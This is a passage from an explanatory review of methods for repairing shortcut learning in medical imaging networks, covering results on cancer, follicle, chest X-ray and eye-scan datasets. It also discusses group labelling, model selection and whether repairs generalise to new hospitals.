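| Concept removed (P-ClArC) | 72.1% (62.6%) | 81.5% (65.3%) | 76.6% (66.7%) |
| Concept penalised (RR-ClArC) | 81.3% (68.7%) | 75.1% (54.9%) | 79.8% (66.7%) |
| Counterfactual images added | 78.7% (45.9%) | 75.4% (36.2%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

Most repairs helped, but none made the networks reliable for every group. The best accuracy for the worst group was 75.6%, so the network still misclassified about one in four of those images. The follicle figures are imprecise because the rarest combination had only about a dozen test images.

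Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and that adding counterfactual images was the most consistent. It had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions. The medical results only partly support this conclusion. Adding counterfactual images came first on the follicles, but on the cancer images with the weaker link it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy for the worst group. Across the three medical versions, its accuracy for the worst group averaged about 50%, the lowest of the five repairs. Group DRO, which uses no explanations, had the highest, at about 65%. Accuracy for the worst group should matter more than average accuracy to a hospital that repairs a model to protect a neglected group of patients.

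There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, and both researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper on it. Their stand-in for the doctor had learned from balanced data that the other methods didn't have. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because the researchers had no spare images for it and reused ones that most of the networks had already memorised. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

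### When simple rebalancing is enough

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested a different set of repairs in networks designed to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. In the training data, patient sex matched the X-ray diagnosis 95% of the time, and an artificial change to the image matched the eye diagnosis equally often.

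The simplest repair, rebalancing, trains the network on the rare combinations more often, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight. Feature disentanglement splits the network's final internal numbers into two parts, one trained to predict the disease and the other to predict the shortcut, and the loss penalizes any statistical dependence between them. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the shortcut from the internal numbers, while the rest of the network is trained to make that classifier fail. All these methods need a shortcut label for every training image.

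The researchers tested the networks on images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the diagnosis and on images in which it usually indicated the wrong diagnosis. The table gives the AUCs.

| Repair | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, no link | Eye scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
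| Split, distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Split, distance correlation, plus rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Split, mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. On the eye scans, adding the split to rebalancing improved the result in the reversed test by eight points. It also made the result more consistent. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 9 points with rebalancing alone and less than half a point with the combination. A developer who rebalances the data and trains only once could therefore end up with a poorly repaired model.

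Without any repair, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex 85% of the time from the part of the X-ray network that was supposed to contain only information about the disease. This fell to 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combined repair, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the rebalanced network and the one with the combined repair had almost the same AUCs. As in the OSCAR experiment, a network can contain information about sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

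The benefits were generally smaller when the link in the training data was weaker. The reversed test is also harsher than anything most hospitals would encounter, because it requires a strong link at one hospital and an equally strong opposite link at another. It is useful mainly for showing whether a model relies on the shortcut.

### Finding the groups and choosing a model

The correct group labels in these comparisons either came with the datasets or were created by the researchers when they built the datasets. A hospital would usually have to create its own. Delzer and Bender tried to create such labels with spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps. A person then looks at the groups and decides which reflect a shortcut.

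The method worked well only for a simple artificial dataset in which the shortcut was the brightness of the background. For the cancer images with the strong link, it picked out images in which a black bar covered part of the tissue, and the researchers couldn't obtain usable labels for the colour difference. Finding the black bar might be useful to an auditor, but she couldn't use those labels to repair the model's reliance on colour.

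For the follicles, the method did produce labels, but some were wrong. Only 63% of the images it assigned to one of the rarer groups belonged there. With these labels, the gain from retraining the last layer fell from about 10 points to less than 4. RR-ClArC had raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels, but with these it lowered accuracy to 68.8%, so a repair based on poor labels can leave a network less accurate than before.

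Even with perfect labels, developers have to choose among many repaired versions. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation set contained only two images from each rare group, so one lucky answer could raise a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. For P-ClArC on the follicles, the version that did best in validation scored 76.6% on the test, while another with one different setting would have scored 81.1%, which nobody could have known without the test images. A hospital with few patients from rare groups might do better to keep some of their images for choosing and checking the repair, even if that leaves fewer for training.

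Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning that networks can often use several redundant shortcuts. If the COVID-19 networks could no longer use the letters on X-rays, they might rely more on the position of the shoulders. After a repair, an auditor therefore has to repeat the whole search for shortcuts and recheck even the features that seemed unimportant the first time.

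### Do repairs hold at other hospitals?

Neither comparison tested repaired networks at a new hospital. The chest X-rays and eye scans used for testing came from the same collections as the training images, and both hospitals in the cancer test had supplied training images. These tests show that a repair can break a known link, but not how well a repaired network would work at a new hospital, where the scanners, patients and ways of recording a diagnosis may also differ.

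In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for shortcuts based on patients' demographic characteristics. They studied models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using data that included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting the shortcuts reduced the differences in errors between groups when the models were tested on data like their training data. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on such data often lost that advantage in new settings. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer.

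This seriously limits the repairs above, since most of them define balance using the patients at one hospital. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it misses 10% of diseased women and 10% of diseased men. If women at the next hospital tend to arrive at an earlier stage of the disease, when it is harder to see, the model may again miss a larger share of women than men. The adjustment equalised the errors for the first hospital's mix of patients but did not make early disease easier to detect.

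Yang and colleagues' result also means that developers can use probes to help choose among repaired models. When several are equally accurate and fair at the original hospital, the one that contains the least demographic information may be the safest to use elsewhere, though it still needs testing there.

Broader changes to the training data can improve a model's performance at new hospitals. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that training on data from several centres improved performance elsewhere, and that adding generated images raised one model's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. Neither change targeted a specific flaw, so the improvements don't show that a model stopped using a particular shortcut. The review also found that specificity, the share of people without a disease whom a model correctly clears, fell by up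 to 24% when models were used on outside data.

All these studies tested their repairs on stored images, so they can't show what happens to patients once clinicians use a repaired model. A hospital that adopts such a model would have to keep recording the suspect feature and compare the model's errors in patients with and without it. It would also have to repeat the check whenever it bought a new scanner or the developer retrained the network, because the retrained network could learn the shortcut again.
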